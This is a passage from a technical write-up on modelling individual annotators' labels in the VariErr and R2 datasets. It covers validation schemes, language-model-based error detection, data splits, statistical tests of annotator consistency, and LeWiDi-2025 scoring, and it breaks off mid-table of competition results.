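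The peer-validated row looks strange because the rule doesn't count the writer's own vote. In the second round, two people accepted each of the three explanations, one for entailment and two for neutral. Annotator 1's explanation passes with the votes of annotators 3 and 4. Annotator 3's explanation has the same two supporters but fails because one of those votes is the writer's own. In effect, an explanation needs three of the four votes if its writer still accepts it, but only two if its writer no longer does.

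Peer validation kept 35 of the 61 neutral labels that their own writers didn't uphold, so the peer-validated labels are not a subset of the self-validated ones. They are the worst of the three versions for predicting individuals. Peer validation removes readings that only one person holds, which an annotator-specific model is supposed to learn, and keeps some that the person no longer holds. It also makes the annotators look more alike. Chance-corrected agreement between two annotators ranged across pairs from 0.31 to 0.42 before validation, from 0.44 to 0.61 after self-validation, and from 0.64 to 0.72 after peer validation. Peer-validated labels are better suited to someone who wants answers that most trained readers would accept.

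The choice between raw and self-validated labels is closer. Raw labels are the answers people first gave, so they suit a model that stands in for someone in an ordinary annotation project, where annotators don't review their answers. But raw labels include slips. If slips are random, no model can predict them, and a model that perfectly predicted every annotator's considered opinion would match about 89% of the raw labels, plus any it matched by luck. Some slips may be habits, though, such as overlooking small added details, and a model could learn those.

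Self-validated labels come closer to what a person thinks on reflection. Using them means dropping an average of 55 of each annotator's 483 labels, mostly entailment and contradiction, and sometimes for no good reason, as with annotator 2's label on the Jesuit item. A useful experiment would be to train one model on raw labels and another on self-validated labels, then test both on raw labels. If the model trained on self-validated labels did better, the withdrawn labels were probably mostly noise. If it did worse than a model trained on an equally small random selection of raw labels, the withdrawn labels probably reflected habits worth learning.

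LeWiDi-2025 used only the first round of VariErr, so its systems also had to reproduce labels that annotators later rejected. At the average rejection rate, this would affect about 23 of the 199 test labels. Chen and colleagues also use first-round labels. Their training, development and test sets contain 1,855 VariErr judgements, but VariErr has only 1,712 self-validated pairs, so at least 143 of the judgements weren't upheld by their writers.

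### Finding errors without asking the writer

Weber-Genzel and colleagues originally built VariErr to test programs that detect annotation errors. A program had to rank the 878 labels from most to least likely to be an error. The score was average precision, which is 100 when all the errors come first and was 14.7 for a random ranking. Methods that track how a small language model learns each label during training scored 22.8 at best. GPT-4, which could read the explanations, scored 31.3. Ranking labels by how few of the four annotators had chosen them scored higher, at 40.8, and ranking them by the other annotators' "yes" votes scored 46.5.

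Even with those votes, 53 of the 100 labels ranked as most suspicious were not errors. Annotators often can't tell from a colleague's explanation whether that colleague will stand by it, which is a good reason to ask the colleague directly.

But asking annotators takes a lot of work, about 164 hours over the two rounds for 500 items. In *EVADE*, Zuo, Plank and Peng (2026) tried replacing the annotators in both rounds with language models. They used four open models from 2024: a small one (7 or 8 billion parameters) and a large one (70 or 72 billion) from each of the Llama and Qwen families.

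In the first step, a model received an item and one of the three labels and had to list every distinct reason for that label. It could give none if the label seemed wrong, but the models hardly ever did this. Three of them gave reasons for all three labels on every item, while the human annotators had explained an average of 1.76 labels per item. Each model wrote between 3,920 and 8,845 explanations, and the four annotators together wrote 1,933.

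The second step was meant to cut this down. Each model scored its own explanations from 0 to 1 for how much sense they made, and a label counted as an error if all of its explanations scored below a threshold. Zuo and colleagues showed the model either one explanation at a time, all of its own explanations for the item, or the explanations from all four models, about 42 per item. The models gave lower scores when they could compare explanations. The large Llama model's average score was 0.85 when it saw each explanation alone and 0.64 when it saw those from all four models together. In that last setting it still accepted 2.33 labels per item, compared with 1.50 after the human annotators' self-validation.

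On the error-detection benchmark, the same model and setting had the best score, 26.8. No other model scored above 22.8, and the small ones did about as well as chance. The best score was still far below that of the human peers' votes.

Zuo and colleagues then tested which labels are most useful for training. They fine-tuned two small classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, to predict soft labels and tested them on 550 other ChaosNLI items. Each training item's target gave equal probability to every label that remained. The table shows the results for RoBERTa when the large Llama model was given everyone's explanations. F1 measures how well the classifier predicts the label itself (higher is better). KL divergence measures how far the predicted distribution is from that of ChaosNLI's 100 annotators per item (lower is better).

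| Training labels | F1 | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Raw human labels | 0.625 | 0.167 |
| Human labels without those the writers rejected | 0.613 | 0.247 |
| Human labels without those Llama rejected | 0.676 | 0.181 |
| Llama's labels before validation | 0.331 | 0.119 |
| Llama's labels after validation | 0.635 | 0.082 |

Removing the labels that annotators had marked as errors in their own work made both scores worse. This doesn't mean the annotators were wrong about their errors, because removing labels leaves many items with a single label and a training target of 100%, while 100 annotators rarely all agree. The fourth row shows how much KL divergence favors spreading probability across the labels. Before validation, Llama had justified all three labels on every item, so the classifier learned to give each label a probability of a third. It predicted the label very poorly, but its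 KL divergence was better than that of the classifier trained on human labels.

The gain in F1 is more convincing. When Zuo and colleagues removed the raw human labels that a language model had rejected, F1 rose in all 24 combinations of language model, setting and classifier, though KL divergence got worse in 23. The procedure still needs human work, because they chose the thresholds by comparing the models' judgments with human labels and validations for the same 500 items.

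A more basic limit of EVADE for annotator-specific prediction is that its labels aren't tied to individual annotators. The method can suggest which labels are defensible for an item, so it might help to clean training data, but it doesn't show which annotator would choose which label.

### What is known about R2

R2 was simpler to collect. Its question pairs come from Quora Question Pairs, a dataset drawn from the website Quora. According to Leonardelli and colleagues, four annotators worked independently, and each gave every pair a single score with a short explanation. All 2,000 scores are present. The description mentions no second round, so we don't know which scores the annotators would take back and can't separate errors from variation as in VariErr.

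Chen and colleagues tell their models that -5 means definitely not paraphrases, 0 means uncertain or mixed, and 5 means definitely paraphrases. Read this way, the score expresses confidence, but people can also use such a scale to rate similarity. Sorensen and Choi (2025) print some of annotator 1's scores in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*. Annotator 1 gave -1 to a pair of questions about what new employees should know before their first day, one at Exact Sciences and one at Garmin, and explained, "The companies are different." The same annotator gave -5 to a question about everyday heroes paired with one about everyday life under Nazi rule. Annotator 1 surely knew that Exact Sciences and Garmin are different companies, so the -1 probably reflects how similar the questions are. An annotator who used the scale for confidence might have given both pairs -5. A model could easily learn this difference,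 which would have more to do with how annotators use the scale than with how they read the questions.

R2 has little documentation. It first came out with LeWiDi-2025. Sorensen and Choi called it unpublished at the time, as did *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), which also describes the annotators as experts. The main account of R2 is a single paragraph by Leonardelli and colleagues, which contains neither the annotators' instructions nor any agreement figures. In 2026, Chen and colleagues still cited the competition paper as the source of the data.

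In Zuo and colleagues' results, "VariErr R2" means the VariErr labels after round two, not the dataset R2. Annotator 1 is a 22-year-old woman in VariErr but a 26-year-old man in R2, so one can't combine the two datasets by annotator number. Some papers number the annotators from 0 to 3 and others from 1 to 4.

### Preparing the data

R2 needs little preparation. In VariErr, the first problem is that one annotator can give an item several labels. The yes-or-no format of LeWiDi-2025 allows several labels, and Sorensen and Choi added only the requirement that at least one answer be yes. Chen and colleagues instead have their models output a single label.

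Whether to keep more than one label per person and item affects few judgements. The LeWiDi training set has 1,505 VariErr labels. By Sorensen and Choi's count, the average annotator labelled about 361 of its items, which makes 1,443 pairs of a person and an item, so at most 62 pairs (about 4%) can have more than one label. Chen and colleagues' total of 1,855 judgements is 78 below the original 1,933, about the drop one would expect from keeping one label per pair. The second labels are still worth keeping where possible, because they mark the items that a person found ambiguous.

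The second problem is missing judgements. Of the 2,000 possible combinations of a person and an item, 1,855 have a label and 145 don't. In those 145 cases, the person presumably answered only "I don't know". There were 331 "I don't know" answers in total, so more than half must have accompanied an ordinary label. A model shouldn't treat a gap as a no to all three labels, so Sarumi and colleagues use a mask to leave gaps out of the training loss. The loss is the sum of m_ia · ℓ_ia divided by the sum of m_ia, where m_ia is 1 if annotator a labelled item i and 0 otherwise, and ℓ_ia is the loss on that judgement.

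All the judgements on an item have to go into the same part of the data. If a random 20% of individual judgements went into the test set instead, then for each test judgement on an item that all four annotators labelled, there would be a 99% chance (1 − 0.2³) that at least one of the other three was in the training or development data. The model could have learned from Cleo's label and explanation before predicting Dan's label on the same sentences. That may be a reasonable way to fill gaps in a partly annotated dataset, but it is much easier than predicting labels for a new item.

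The two main sets of splits both keep items together and otherwise differ a good deal.

| Dataset and split | Items (train / development / test) | Labels or scores (train / development / test) |
|---|---|---|
| VariErr, LeWiDi-2025 | 388 / 50 / 50 | 1,505 / 187 / 199 |
| VariErr, Chen and colleagues | 300 / 100 / 100 | 1,055 / 400 / 400 |
| R2, LeWiDi-2025 | 400 / 50 / 50 | 1,600 / 200 / 200 |
| R2, Chen and colleagues | 300 / 100 / 100 | 1,200 / 400 / 400 |

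The LeWiDi version of VariErr adds up to 488 items and 1,891 labels, although Leonardelli and colleagues give the totals as 500 and 1,933. Anyone comparing results should check which items are missing.

Chen and colleagues' development and test sets contain only items that all four annotators judged. In the training set, 106 of the 300 items lack a judgement from at least one annotator. This split makes testing simpler and treats the annotators equally. But it also excludes from the test set every item on which an annotator couldn't settle on any label, so the test items may be a little easier than VariErr as a whole.

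The LeWiDi split leaves more data for training, about 361 labelled items per person compared with 264, but its test set is so small that a single item is 2% of it. Contradiction makes up 30% of the labels in the development set, compared with 19% in training and 23% in the test set, so a threshold that works best on the development data may produce too many contradictions elsewhere. Scores on the two splits therefore can't be compared directly.

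No split can guarantee that a language model hasn't seen the test items. Weber-Genzel and colleagues assumed that GPT-4 had seen the MultiNLI sentences but not the new labels and explanations. That was a safe assumption in 2024. But the annotations have been public since then, and the LeWiDi test labels have been public since the competition ended, so newer models may have seen the answers too.

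## Testing whether annotators differ consistently

A model can learn to tell Cleo's labels from Dan's only if they differ in a way that carries over to new items. Chen and colleagues looked for such differences in VariErr and R2 before training any model to imitate annotators. Chew and colleagues used statistical models to find the sources of errors and disagreements in VariErr. The tests become more complex, starting with one that needs only the labels.

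### Label habits

Two people can agree often just because both favour the same label. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which two annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each kept their own mix of labels but assigned them to items at random. For VariErr annotators 2 and 3, multiplying their shares of each label and adding the results gives p_e = 0.21 × 0.31 (entailment) + 0.59 × 0.44 (neutral) + 0.20 × 0.25 (contradiction) ≈ 0.37.

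Chen and colleagues found kappas between 0.31 and 0.41 for the six pairs of VariErr annotators. Chance agreement was near 0.4, so each pair gave the same label on roughly 60% of the items.

The kappas for the six pairs of annotators range from 0.31 to 0.41, but sampling error alone could explain that spread. Each pair shares only some 430 labelled items, so each kappa has a standard error of about 0.04. Six values with that much error would typically span about 0.1 even if the true agreement were the same for every pair. The kappas show that the annotators disagree a lot, but not that their disagreements follow a pattern.

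The label proportions are better evidence. Annotator 2's share of neutral labels is 15 percentage points higher than annotator 3's, a gap of more than four standard errors, so at least this difference is real.

Kappa doesn't suit R2, because it treats scores of 4 and 5 as being as different as scores of -5 and 5. Chen and colleagues therefore used the average gap between two people's scores for the same pair of questions. This gap was 1.52 points for the closest two annotators and 4.17 for the furthest apart, out of a possible 10. Annotator 1 gave low scores 59% of the time, while annotator 2 gave high scores 79% of the time. A model could improve its predictions on R2 a good deal by learning just one number per person, their typical score.

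### Shuffling names within an item

Annotators' explanations can be compared in many more ways than their labels. Chen and colleagues computed 20 simple features of each explanation, such as its length, how often it uses modal words like "might" and "could", whether it contains a negation, and how much of the premise it repeats. In VariErr, annotator 0 wrote the longest explanations on average, and annotator 2 used the most modal words and was the most likely to write in the first person.

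Averages like these would differ a little even if nobody had any habits. To find out how much, the researchers kept each item's responses unchanged and randomly reassigned the annotators' names among them. Suppose Cleo always writes 20 words and the other three always write 10. After the shuffle, the name "Cleo" is on the long explanation in only about a quarter of the items, so her average drops to about the same as everyone else's. If a different person had written the long explanation each time, the shuffle would make little difference to the averages.

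This procedure controls for content because it shuffles responses only among the annotators of the same item. A complicated sentence pair may make everyone write more, but each annotator has one of those longer responses both before and after the shuffle.

The measure of how much annotators differ on a feature was η², the share of the feature's variance that lies between people's averages:

η² = Σ_a n_a (m_a − m)² / Σ (x − m)²

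Annotator a wrote n_a explanations, whose values x have an average of m_a, and m is the average of all the values. Chen and colleagues averaged η² over the 20 features and repeated the shuffle 5,000 times.

| | Real names | Shuffled names (average) | Features that differed more than by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| VariErr | 0.0385 | 0.00645 | 15 of 20 |
| R2 | 0.1291 | 0.00745 | 18 of 20 |

The p-value was 0.0002 for both datasets, the lowest that 5,000 shuffles can give, so apparently no shuffle produced differences as large as the real ones. But the effect is small in VariErr, where the writer's identity accounts for less than 4% of the variance in a typical feature of an explanation, compared with 13% in R2.

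(The shuffled values suggest that the test used only about 100 items. With complete responses to n items, η² after shuffling averages at most 1/n, which would be 0.002 for all 500. If so, the habits were visible in a fifth of the data.)

This test shuffles the labels together with the explanations, so it mixes labelling habits with writing habits. Someone who often answers neutral will often write that something is "not" mentioned, and this counts as a difference in style. As an easy first step with any new dataset, a researcher who only wants to predict labels could shuffle the labels alone in the same way and check how often the shuffled label proportions differ between annotators as much as the real ones do.

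### Guessing who gave a judgement

An annotator's habit may be real on average but too weak to notice in a single judgement, so Chen and colleagues trained classifiers to guess which of the four annotators had given each judgement. They trained on 250 items and tested on the other 250, so a classifier couldn't succeed by remembering items. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

The 20 features alone gave 50.2% accuracy on VariErr. The researchers then tried embeddings, where a language model turns each text into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. When they embedded the premise, hypothesis, label and explanation together, accuracy was only 41.9%. All four judgements on an item contain the same premise and hypothesis, so the vectors mostly reflect what the item is about.

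To reduce this problem, they embedded the two sentences separately as E0, and the label and explanation as E2. But an explanation about newspaper prices will itself mention newspapers, so E2 still contains some of the item's content. They removed the part of E2 that points in the same direction as E0:

E4 = norm(E2 − (E2 · E0) E0)

All the vectors have length 1. The dot product E2 · E0 measures how far E2 points along E0, and "norm" scales the result back to length 1. In a made-up example with two dimensions, the item is E0 = (1, 0), Ana's response is (0.8, 0.6) and Ben's is (0.8, −0.6). Both dot products are 0.8. Subtracting 0.8 × (1, 0) from each response removes what Ana and Ben have in common and leaves only the parts that differ, (0, 0.6) and (0, −0.6), which norm scales to (0, 1) and (0, −1).

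| What the classifier received | VariErr | R2 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 simple features | 50.2% | 76.7% |
| Sentences, label and explanation embedded together | 41.9% | 76.6% |
| Label and explanation (E2) | 52.9% | 86.7% |
| E2 − E0, rescaled | 52.5% | 85.3% |
| E2 without the direction of E0 (E4) | 56.5% | 87.5% |

Chen and colleagues checked how much content was left by trying to reconstruct E0 from the other vectors with a linear regression. On VariErr, the regression recovered 18% of the variance in E0 from E2 and only 4.5% from E4. It recovered more, 32%, when E0 was simply subtracted, presumably because subtraction adds a negative copy of the sentences to every vector. E4 may still contain some content that a linear regression can't detect.

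The classifier recognised some annotators more easily than others. With E4, it correctly attributed 66% of annotator 3's VariErr judgements but only 44% of annotator 1's. In R2, 73 of its 125 errors were mix-ups between annotators 0 and 3.

### Why averaging helps

Chen and colleagues next gave the classifier the average of several judgements by the same person on different items. We can think of each vector as s_a + c_ia, where s_a is the same in everything annotator a writes and c_ia changes from item to item. The average of m vectors is then s_a plus the average of m c's. If the c's are unrelated, they largely cancel out, and the typical size of their average shrinks by a factor of √m, which is about 7 for 50 judgements, while s_a does not shrink.

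| Judgements averaged | VariErr | R2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.3% | 87.8% |
| 3 | 68.4% | 96.4% |
| 5 | 78.8% | 98.8% |
| 10 | 85.3% | 100% |
| 20 | 92.3% | 100% |
| 50 | 96.4% | 100% |

(The classifier is again using E4. The first row differs slightly from the earlier table because the researchers drew the test judgements at random.)

So annotators do differ in ways that persist across items. But with enough judgements, even a tiny constant difference would identify someone almost every time, so the high percentages at the bottom of the table don't show how large the differences are. The first row is more relevant to predicting one label on one new item, where there is nothing to average. Chen and colleagues also found that classifiers trained on larger groups tended to get worse at recognising single judgements.

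The 96.4% is also less certain than it looks. The VariErr test set had about 230 judgements per annotator, enough for four separate groups of 50. The researchers drew 160 groups per annotator, so the groups overlapped heavily and the classifier was in effect tested on much the same evidence many times. This matters less for R2, where ten judgements were already enough. (Chen and colleagues later use a classifier of this kind to score explanations written by language models.)

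### How much the labels contribute

All of these classifiers had access to the explanations. Annotators can write in recognisably different ways and still give the same labels, so the results don't show that a classifier could identify an annotator from labels alone.

The item about an author's hunches, which Hong and colleagues found in both VariErr and LiveNLI, illustrates this. VariErr annotators 0, 1 and 2 all answered neutral, so their labels don't distinguish them. But annotator 2 wrote, "The judgment of the hunches is not given in the context," and, on an unrelated item about a woman who opens a door, "The attempt of the woman is not given in the context." Annotator 1 called both matters "not clear". After a few more of these explanations, a reader could probably recognise annotator 2 by this wording without knowing anything about how that person reads a sentence pair.

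To test whether obvious markers of style explained their results, Chen and colleagues removed everything from E4 that a linear regression could predict from the 20 features. With groups of 20 judgements, the classifier still identified the annotator 98% of the time on VariErr and 100% on R2, so it isn't relying only on things like length and quotation marks. But a favourite phrase such as "not given in the context" could easily still give an annotator away, since none of the 20 features measures it directly. The researchers attribute the signal to both how people interpret the items and how they write, which seems right.

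We can estimate from Hong and colleagues' percentages how well labels alone would identify an annotator. The best guess for a neutral label in VariErr is annotator 2, who uses it most, and the best guess for entailment or contradiction is annotator 3. With equally many labels from each person, these guesses are right (59.1 + 30.8 + 24.8) / 4 = 29% of the time, barely better than chance. By a rough calculation from the same percentages, counting the labels in a random batch of 50 would identify the person a little more than half the time, compared with 96.4% when the explanations are included.

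These estimates ignore which item each label belongs to, which could matter a lot. Ana and Ben may use neutral equally often but for different kinds of sentences, and a classifier that saw both the items and the labels could learn this. It still couldn't tell annotators apart on items where they all agree, and the four annotators gave the same label on 44% of the VariErr items that Hong and colleagues compared. None of Chen and colleagues' tests isolates habits that link a person's labels to the content of the items, which are the most important kind for predicting labels.

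### Errors under shared and individual truth

Chew and colleagues studied the same question with mixed-effects logistic regression. Logistic regression predicts the logit of a probability p, which is the logarithm of the odds, log(p / (1 − p)). A mixed-effects model includes both ordinary coefficients and random effects. It treats each person's random effect as a draw from a bell curve centred on zero and estimates the curve's variance, which is larger when people differ more.

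Their first model assumes a shared truth, which they take to be the label whose explanations received the most approvals in VariErr's second round:

logit P(Z_ijt = 1) = X_j β + ρ_i + σ_ijt

Z_ijt is 1 if annotator i's label on item j counts as an error. X_j contains features of the item and β their coefficients. As before, ρ_i is the annotator's standing tendency and σ_ijt is passing noise on trial t. Chew and colleagues first fitted a version with a random effect for each item in place of the features. The variance was 0.55 for items and 0.09 for annotators, so whether a label departs from the consensus depends much more on the item than on the annotator.

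They then tested whether features of the text explained the differences between items. Sentence length and overlap in words, names and numbers had no detectable effect. A negation in only one of the two sentences raised the odds of an error by 22%, but this effect disappeared once the model included how ambiguous the item was.

Chew and colleagues also report a variance of 0.05 between trials, which they take as a sign of situational noise. This is hard to accept, because nobody in VariErr labelled the same item on two occasions. The two "trials" are two ways of coding the same label. The first only checks whether the label matches the consensus, and the second also considers whether the annotator later upheld their explanation for it. Under the second rule, a label that departs from the consensus doesn't count as an error if its annotator later rejects it. The difference between trials therefore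 comes from the coding rules, and we can't use it to tell whether annotators were tired or distracted.

The second model gives each annotator their own truth:

logit P(Z_ij = 1) = X_j β + ρ_i

Now Z_ij is 1 if annotator i later rejected their own label and explanation. The variances were reversed, at 1.41 for annotators and almost zero for items. In the model, a typical annotator rejects about 7% of their own judgements. The rate is 21% for an annotator one standard deviation above average on the logit scale, and 2% for an annotator one standard deviation below.

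Chew and colleagues conclude from this that disagreement mainly reflects stable tendencies of the annotators. But the model predicts how often annotators take back their own labels. Dan might take back many labels because he was careless in the first round or because he was severe in the second. Neither would mean that he has his own consistent way of reading sentence pairs.

### Who accepts whose explanations

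The third model uses all the second-round verdicts, in which each annotator judged everyone's explanations. Written with words for the random effects, it is:

logit P(V_kij = 1) = α + labeller_i + judge_k + item_j + pair_ik

V_kij is 1 if judge k accepted the explanation that labeller i wrote for item j. The labeller effect is large if some labellers write explanations that everyone finds convincing, and the judge effect is large if some judges accept more explanations than others. The pair effect covers what remains for a particular judge and labeller, for example if Cleo accepts Dan's explanations more often than her leniency and his persuasiveness would predict.

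Chew and colleagues report the four variances, but to see how much each contributes, we also need the variance the model leaves unexplained. A standard method assumes that each yes-or-no verdict depends on a hidden continuous quantity, here how much sense the explanation seems to make, and that the judge says yes when this quantity passes a threshold. In a logistic model, the unexplained part of this quantity has a variance of π²/3, or about 3.29. *General contextual effects on neglected tropical disease risk in rural Kenya* uses the same method for infections, and notes that a hidden scale is harder to justify when the outcome is truly discrete. The assumption is fairly natural here, since explanations can make more or less sense.

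The total is 0.94 + 1.16 + 0.02 + 0.23 + 3.29 = 5.64, which gives these shares:

| Source | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 1.16 | 21% |
| Item | 0.94 | 17% |
| Labeller-judge pairing | 0.23 | 4% |
| Labeller | 0.02 | under 1% |
| Unexplained | 3.29 | 58% |

With all the random effects at zero, the chance of acceptance is about 90%. A judge one standard deviation more lenient than average accepts 97%, and one who is one standard deviation stricter accepts 77%. Shifting the pairing effect by one standard deviation only changes the chance of acceptance to 94% or 86%.

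### Does individual truth fit better?

Chew and colleagues specify in advance that the item variance should be much larger than the other three if items have a shared truth, and that the labeller and pairing variances should be much larger than the item variance if truth is individual. They conclude that VariErr is closer to individual truth.

The labeller and pairing variances add up to 0.25, about a quarter of the item variance, which is the opposite of what individual truth requires. The shared-truth condition also fails, but only because the judges vary so much. The case for individual truth therefore depends heavily on the judge variance, which Chew and colleagues interpret as evidence of "enduring individual stances".

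A simpler explanation is that some judges are strict. In one VariErr item from Weber-Genzel and colleagues, Tommy brings a picture down with terrific force "on his head", and the hypothesis is that Tommy hurt his own head. The annotators wrote five explanations, three for entailment and one each for neutral and contradiction. Annotator 4 rejected all five, including their own. The other three annotators all accepted the same four explanations, although these supported two different labels. If annotator 4 had a rival reading, we would expect them to accept at least the explanation they wrote, so it seems more likely that they have a high standard for what makes sense.

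Researchers in other fields treat this kind of variance with caution. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* measures how far people's impressions of a voice are personal. Participants' overall ratings may differ only because people use the scale differently. The study therefore counts an impression as personal only if it shows up in the interaction between participant and voice, meaning that people differ in which voices they find attractive.

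Strictness would also explain the second model's results. The labeller variance was only 0.02. If annotators differed greatly in how carefully they labelled, judges should have found some people's explanations much less acceptable than others', which would have made this variance larger. So the annotators who rejected far more of their own work were most likely stricter judges rather than worse labellers.

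The pairing effect is closer to what individual truth predicts, but some or all of it could come from people favouring their own explanations. Four of the 16 labeller-judge pairings are annotators judging themselves, so such a preference would create pairing variance even without any affinity between different people. For example, if everyone had three times the odds of accepting their own explanations as anyone else's, the variance would be about 0.23 (0.25 × 0.75 × (ln 3)²), the same as the estimate. The real preference may well be weaker. Refitting the model without self-judgements would show how much of the effect remains.

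Even without these problems, four people are too few to measure how much annotators vary. If we knew each annotator's leniency exactly and found a variance of 1.16 among the four, the 95% confidence interval for the variance among annotators in general would run from about 0.4 to 16. We therefore couldn't tell whether annotators vary more than items do.

Only the first of the three models is directly about labels. In that model, by the same calculation as before, items account for 14% of the variance in departures from the consensus and annotators for 2%. This fits poorly with the individual-truth conclusion, but it isn't strong evidence for a shared truth. When four people split two against two, at least two of them must depart from the consensus, whatever their reasons. Split items will therefore have more "errors" than unanimous ones even if every annotator is perfectly consistent. For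 example, Cleo and Dan, who always answer neutral on split items, would produce the same pattern.

Chew and colleagues are more careful in their discussion of limitations than in their conclusion. They describe their diagnostic as evidence for human label variation, not proof of it. They say the sources of variance can be hard to separate when there are few annotators and few repeated judgements, and that they had no information about things like expertise that might explain why annotators differed. They also point out that specialists might agree with each other because they know more than novices, in which case the pattern wouldn't show that several answers are equally valid.

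A more basic problem is that none of the models has a term for each combination of judge and item, so none can estimate δ_ij, the stable personal reading that defines individual truth. The pairing effect averages over all 500 items, so it measures only whether two people generally accept each other's explanations. If Ana reads one sentence differently from everyone else and would do so again next year, that difference is counted in the unexplained 58%, along with chance.

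This term can be large. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three annotators rated emojis that several language models had produced for the same sentences. Each person rated every sentence more than once, with different emojis, so the analysis could separate personal reactions to a sentence from noise. The combination of annotator and item accounted for 22.9% of the variance, compared with 29.1% for the annotator alone and 7.3% for the item alone. Rating emojis is more subjective than judging inference, so the figure for NLI could be much lower.

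VariErr would allow a similar analysis, since each judge assessed almost four explanations per item. The model would need to account for which label each explanation supports, because accepting every explanation for an item is different from accepting only those for entailment. A cleaner test would be to have the same people label the same items again after a few months, without seeing anyone's explanations in between. If a person repeated their label on items where others consistently chose a different one, that would be direct evidence of a personal reading.

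## Scoring predictions for a named annotator

If annotators differ consistently, a model that has learned their habits should predict their labels on new items better than a model that hasn't. Testing this requires a score for individual labels and baselines to compare the model with. LeWiDi-2025 supplied a common set of scores for VariErr and R2, but its baselines were weak.

### Error rates and distances

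Leonardelli and colleagues call the prediction of soft labels Task A and the prediction of annotator-specific labels Task B. For yes-or-no labels, Task B uses the error rate, the share of an item's annotators whose label the system got wrong:

error rate = Σ_k |t_k − p_k| / a

Here, a is the number of annotators, t_k is the label annotator k gave (1 for yes, 0 for no), and p_k is the label the system predicted for that annotator. In one item from the competition's irony dataset, someone answers "Oh dear" with "It's ok, wine has fixed everything", and all three annotators found the reply ironic. A system that predicts yes, yes and no has an error rate of 1/3 on this item. The final score is the average over all items.

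On R2's scale from -5 to 5, a near miss should cost less than a wild guess. Task B therefore uses the normalized absolute distance:

distance = (1/a) Σ_k |t_k − p_k| / s

The range of the scale, s, is 10 for R2. For the two questions about aliens, the four annotators gave -1, -3, 5 and 4. If a system predicts -2, -2, 3 and 5, it misses by 1, 1, 2 and 1 points, or 1.25 on average, and its distance is 0.125. Multiplying a distance by ten gives the average miss in points. (The task paper's formula also multiplies by 100, but its results are on the 0-to-1 scale used here.)

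The same item shows how much worse a model can do when it does not account for who is answering. If it predicts the same score for all four annotators, the best prediction is any score from -1 to 4. The errors then total 13 points, for a distance of 0.325.

### Why the VariErr score is not one minus accuracy

VariErr allows several labels per person, so its score is a multilabel error rate, the average of the error rates for entailment, neutral and contradiction. A system that predicts neutral for everyone on "yeah i can believe that", which split the annotators two against two, would be wrong for at least two of them.

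| Label | True answers, annotators 1 to 4 | Predicted answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2/4 |
| Neutral | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2/4 |
| Contradiction | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0/4 |

The average is 1/3, although the system got half of the labels wrong. Whenever it confuses two labels, it still gets credit for correctly rejecting the third. If every annotator gives one label and the system predicts one, each mistake makes two of the three answers wrong, so

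multilabel error rate = (2/3) × (1 − accuracy)

and accuracy is 1 − 1.5 × the error rate. An error rate of 0.345 therefore means that the system got about 48% of the labels right, not 65.5%.

The conversion is only approximate for the real test set. Sarumi and colleagues report 54 labels from annotator 3 on 50 items, so some answers must contain more than one label. The measure gives partial credit for these. If someone chose both entailment and neutral, predicting only neutral gives an error of 1/3, while predicting only contradiction gives an error of 1.

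With this way of scoring, a system that answers no to all three labels has an error rate of exactly 1/3 on single-label data, even though it never predicts anyone's label. Always answering neutral has a higher error rate if neutral makes up less than half of the labels, as it does in the test set (46.7%). Anyone reporting this score should also report plain label accuracy.

### What a model has to beat

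The simplest baseline predicts each annotator's most frequent label for every item. In VariErr that label is neutral for all four annotators, and predicting it would be right about 52% of the time over the whole dataset.

The most frequent score is a poor baseline for R2, and beating it doesn't mean much, because the constant guess with the smallest average error is a person's median score. Suppose Ana gives a score of -5 to 40% of the pairs, 3 to 30% and 4 to 30%. Always guessing -5 misses by 5.1 points on average, while always guessing her median, 3, misses by 3.5. In LeWiDi-2025, the most frequent score had a distance of 0.362 on R2, barely better than random guessing at 0.367.

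Another annotator's label makes a tougher comparison. We can estimate how often two VariErr annotators match by solving the formula for kappa for the observed agreement:

p_o = p_e + κ(1 − p_e)

Chen and colleagues put the pooled shares of the three labels at about 0.31, 0.52 and 0.17, which makes chance agreement 0.31² + 0.52² + 0.17² ≈ 0.40. With kappas of 0.31 to 0.41, one annotator's own labels therefore match another's on roughly 58% to 64% of items. This too is an estimate over the whole dataset, and it assumes the same chance agreement for every pair. The slightly different label shares in the LeWiDi version lower both ends of the range by about a percentage point.

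For R2, the average gaps of 1.52 to 4.17 points between pairs of annotators correspond directly to distances of 0.152 to 0.417.

Neither of these baselines shows whether a model has learned anything about individuals. Testing that requires an otherwise identical model that isn't told who the annotator is. Such a model can still do well, because the four VariErr annotators were unanimous on about 44% of items, and on the others the most common label had two or three of the four votes. A model that always picked the most common label would therefore be right between 72% (0.44 + 0.56 × 0.5) and 86% (0.44 + 0.56 × 0.75) of the time. Knowing who the annotator is can only help with the remaining 14% to 28% of labels.

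A model can improve a lot on VariErr just by getting better at inference. If its accuracy rises from 55% to 65%, it may have learned the annotators' habits, or it may have become better at guessing what people in general would answer.

In practice, identity-blind models have performed much worse than this limit. The McMaster team tested two on VariErr in *The 4th Workshop on Perspectivist Approaches to NLP* (Association for Computational Linguistics, 2025). A fine-tuned RoBERTa had an error rate of 0.350 and a prompted Mistral model 0.360, both slightly worse than always predicting the most frequent label. An annotator-aware model could easily beat these results without having learned much about individual annotators.

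A more direct check is to score the predictions for one annotator against another's labels. If a model has learned how Cleo differs from Dan, its predictions for Cleo should fit Cleo's labels better than they fit Dan's. This comparison needs no second model, and a general improvement in inference can't explain the result. It works best on items where the two disagree, because when they agree, a prediction scores the same against both.

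### The LeWiDi-2025 results

Fifty-three people registered for the competition. The leaderboards list 13 teams, nine of which attempted Task B. The task paper gives 15 teams overall and 11 for Task B, apparently because it counts the two baselines. Nine teams wrote papers about their systems. During the evaluation phase, teams received the test items without labels and submitted their predictions.

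The table shows the Task B results on VariErr and R2, with approximate accuracies and average misses calculated from the official scores.

| System | VariErr error rate | Approximate label accuracy | R2 distance | Average miss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| twinhter | 0.124 | 81% | 0.080 | 0.8 |
| DeMeVa | 0.228 | 66% | 0.134 | 1.3 |
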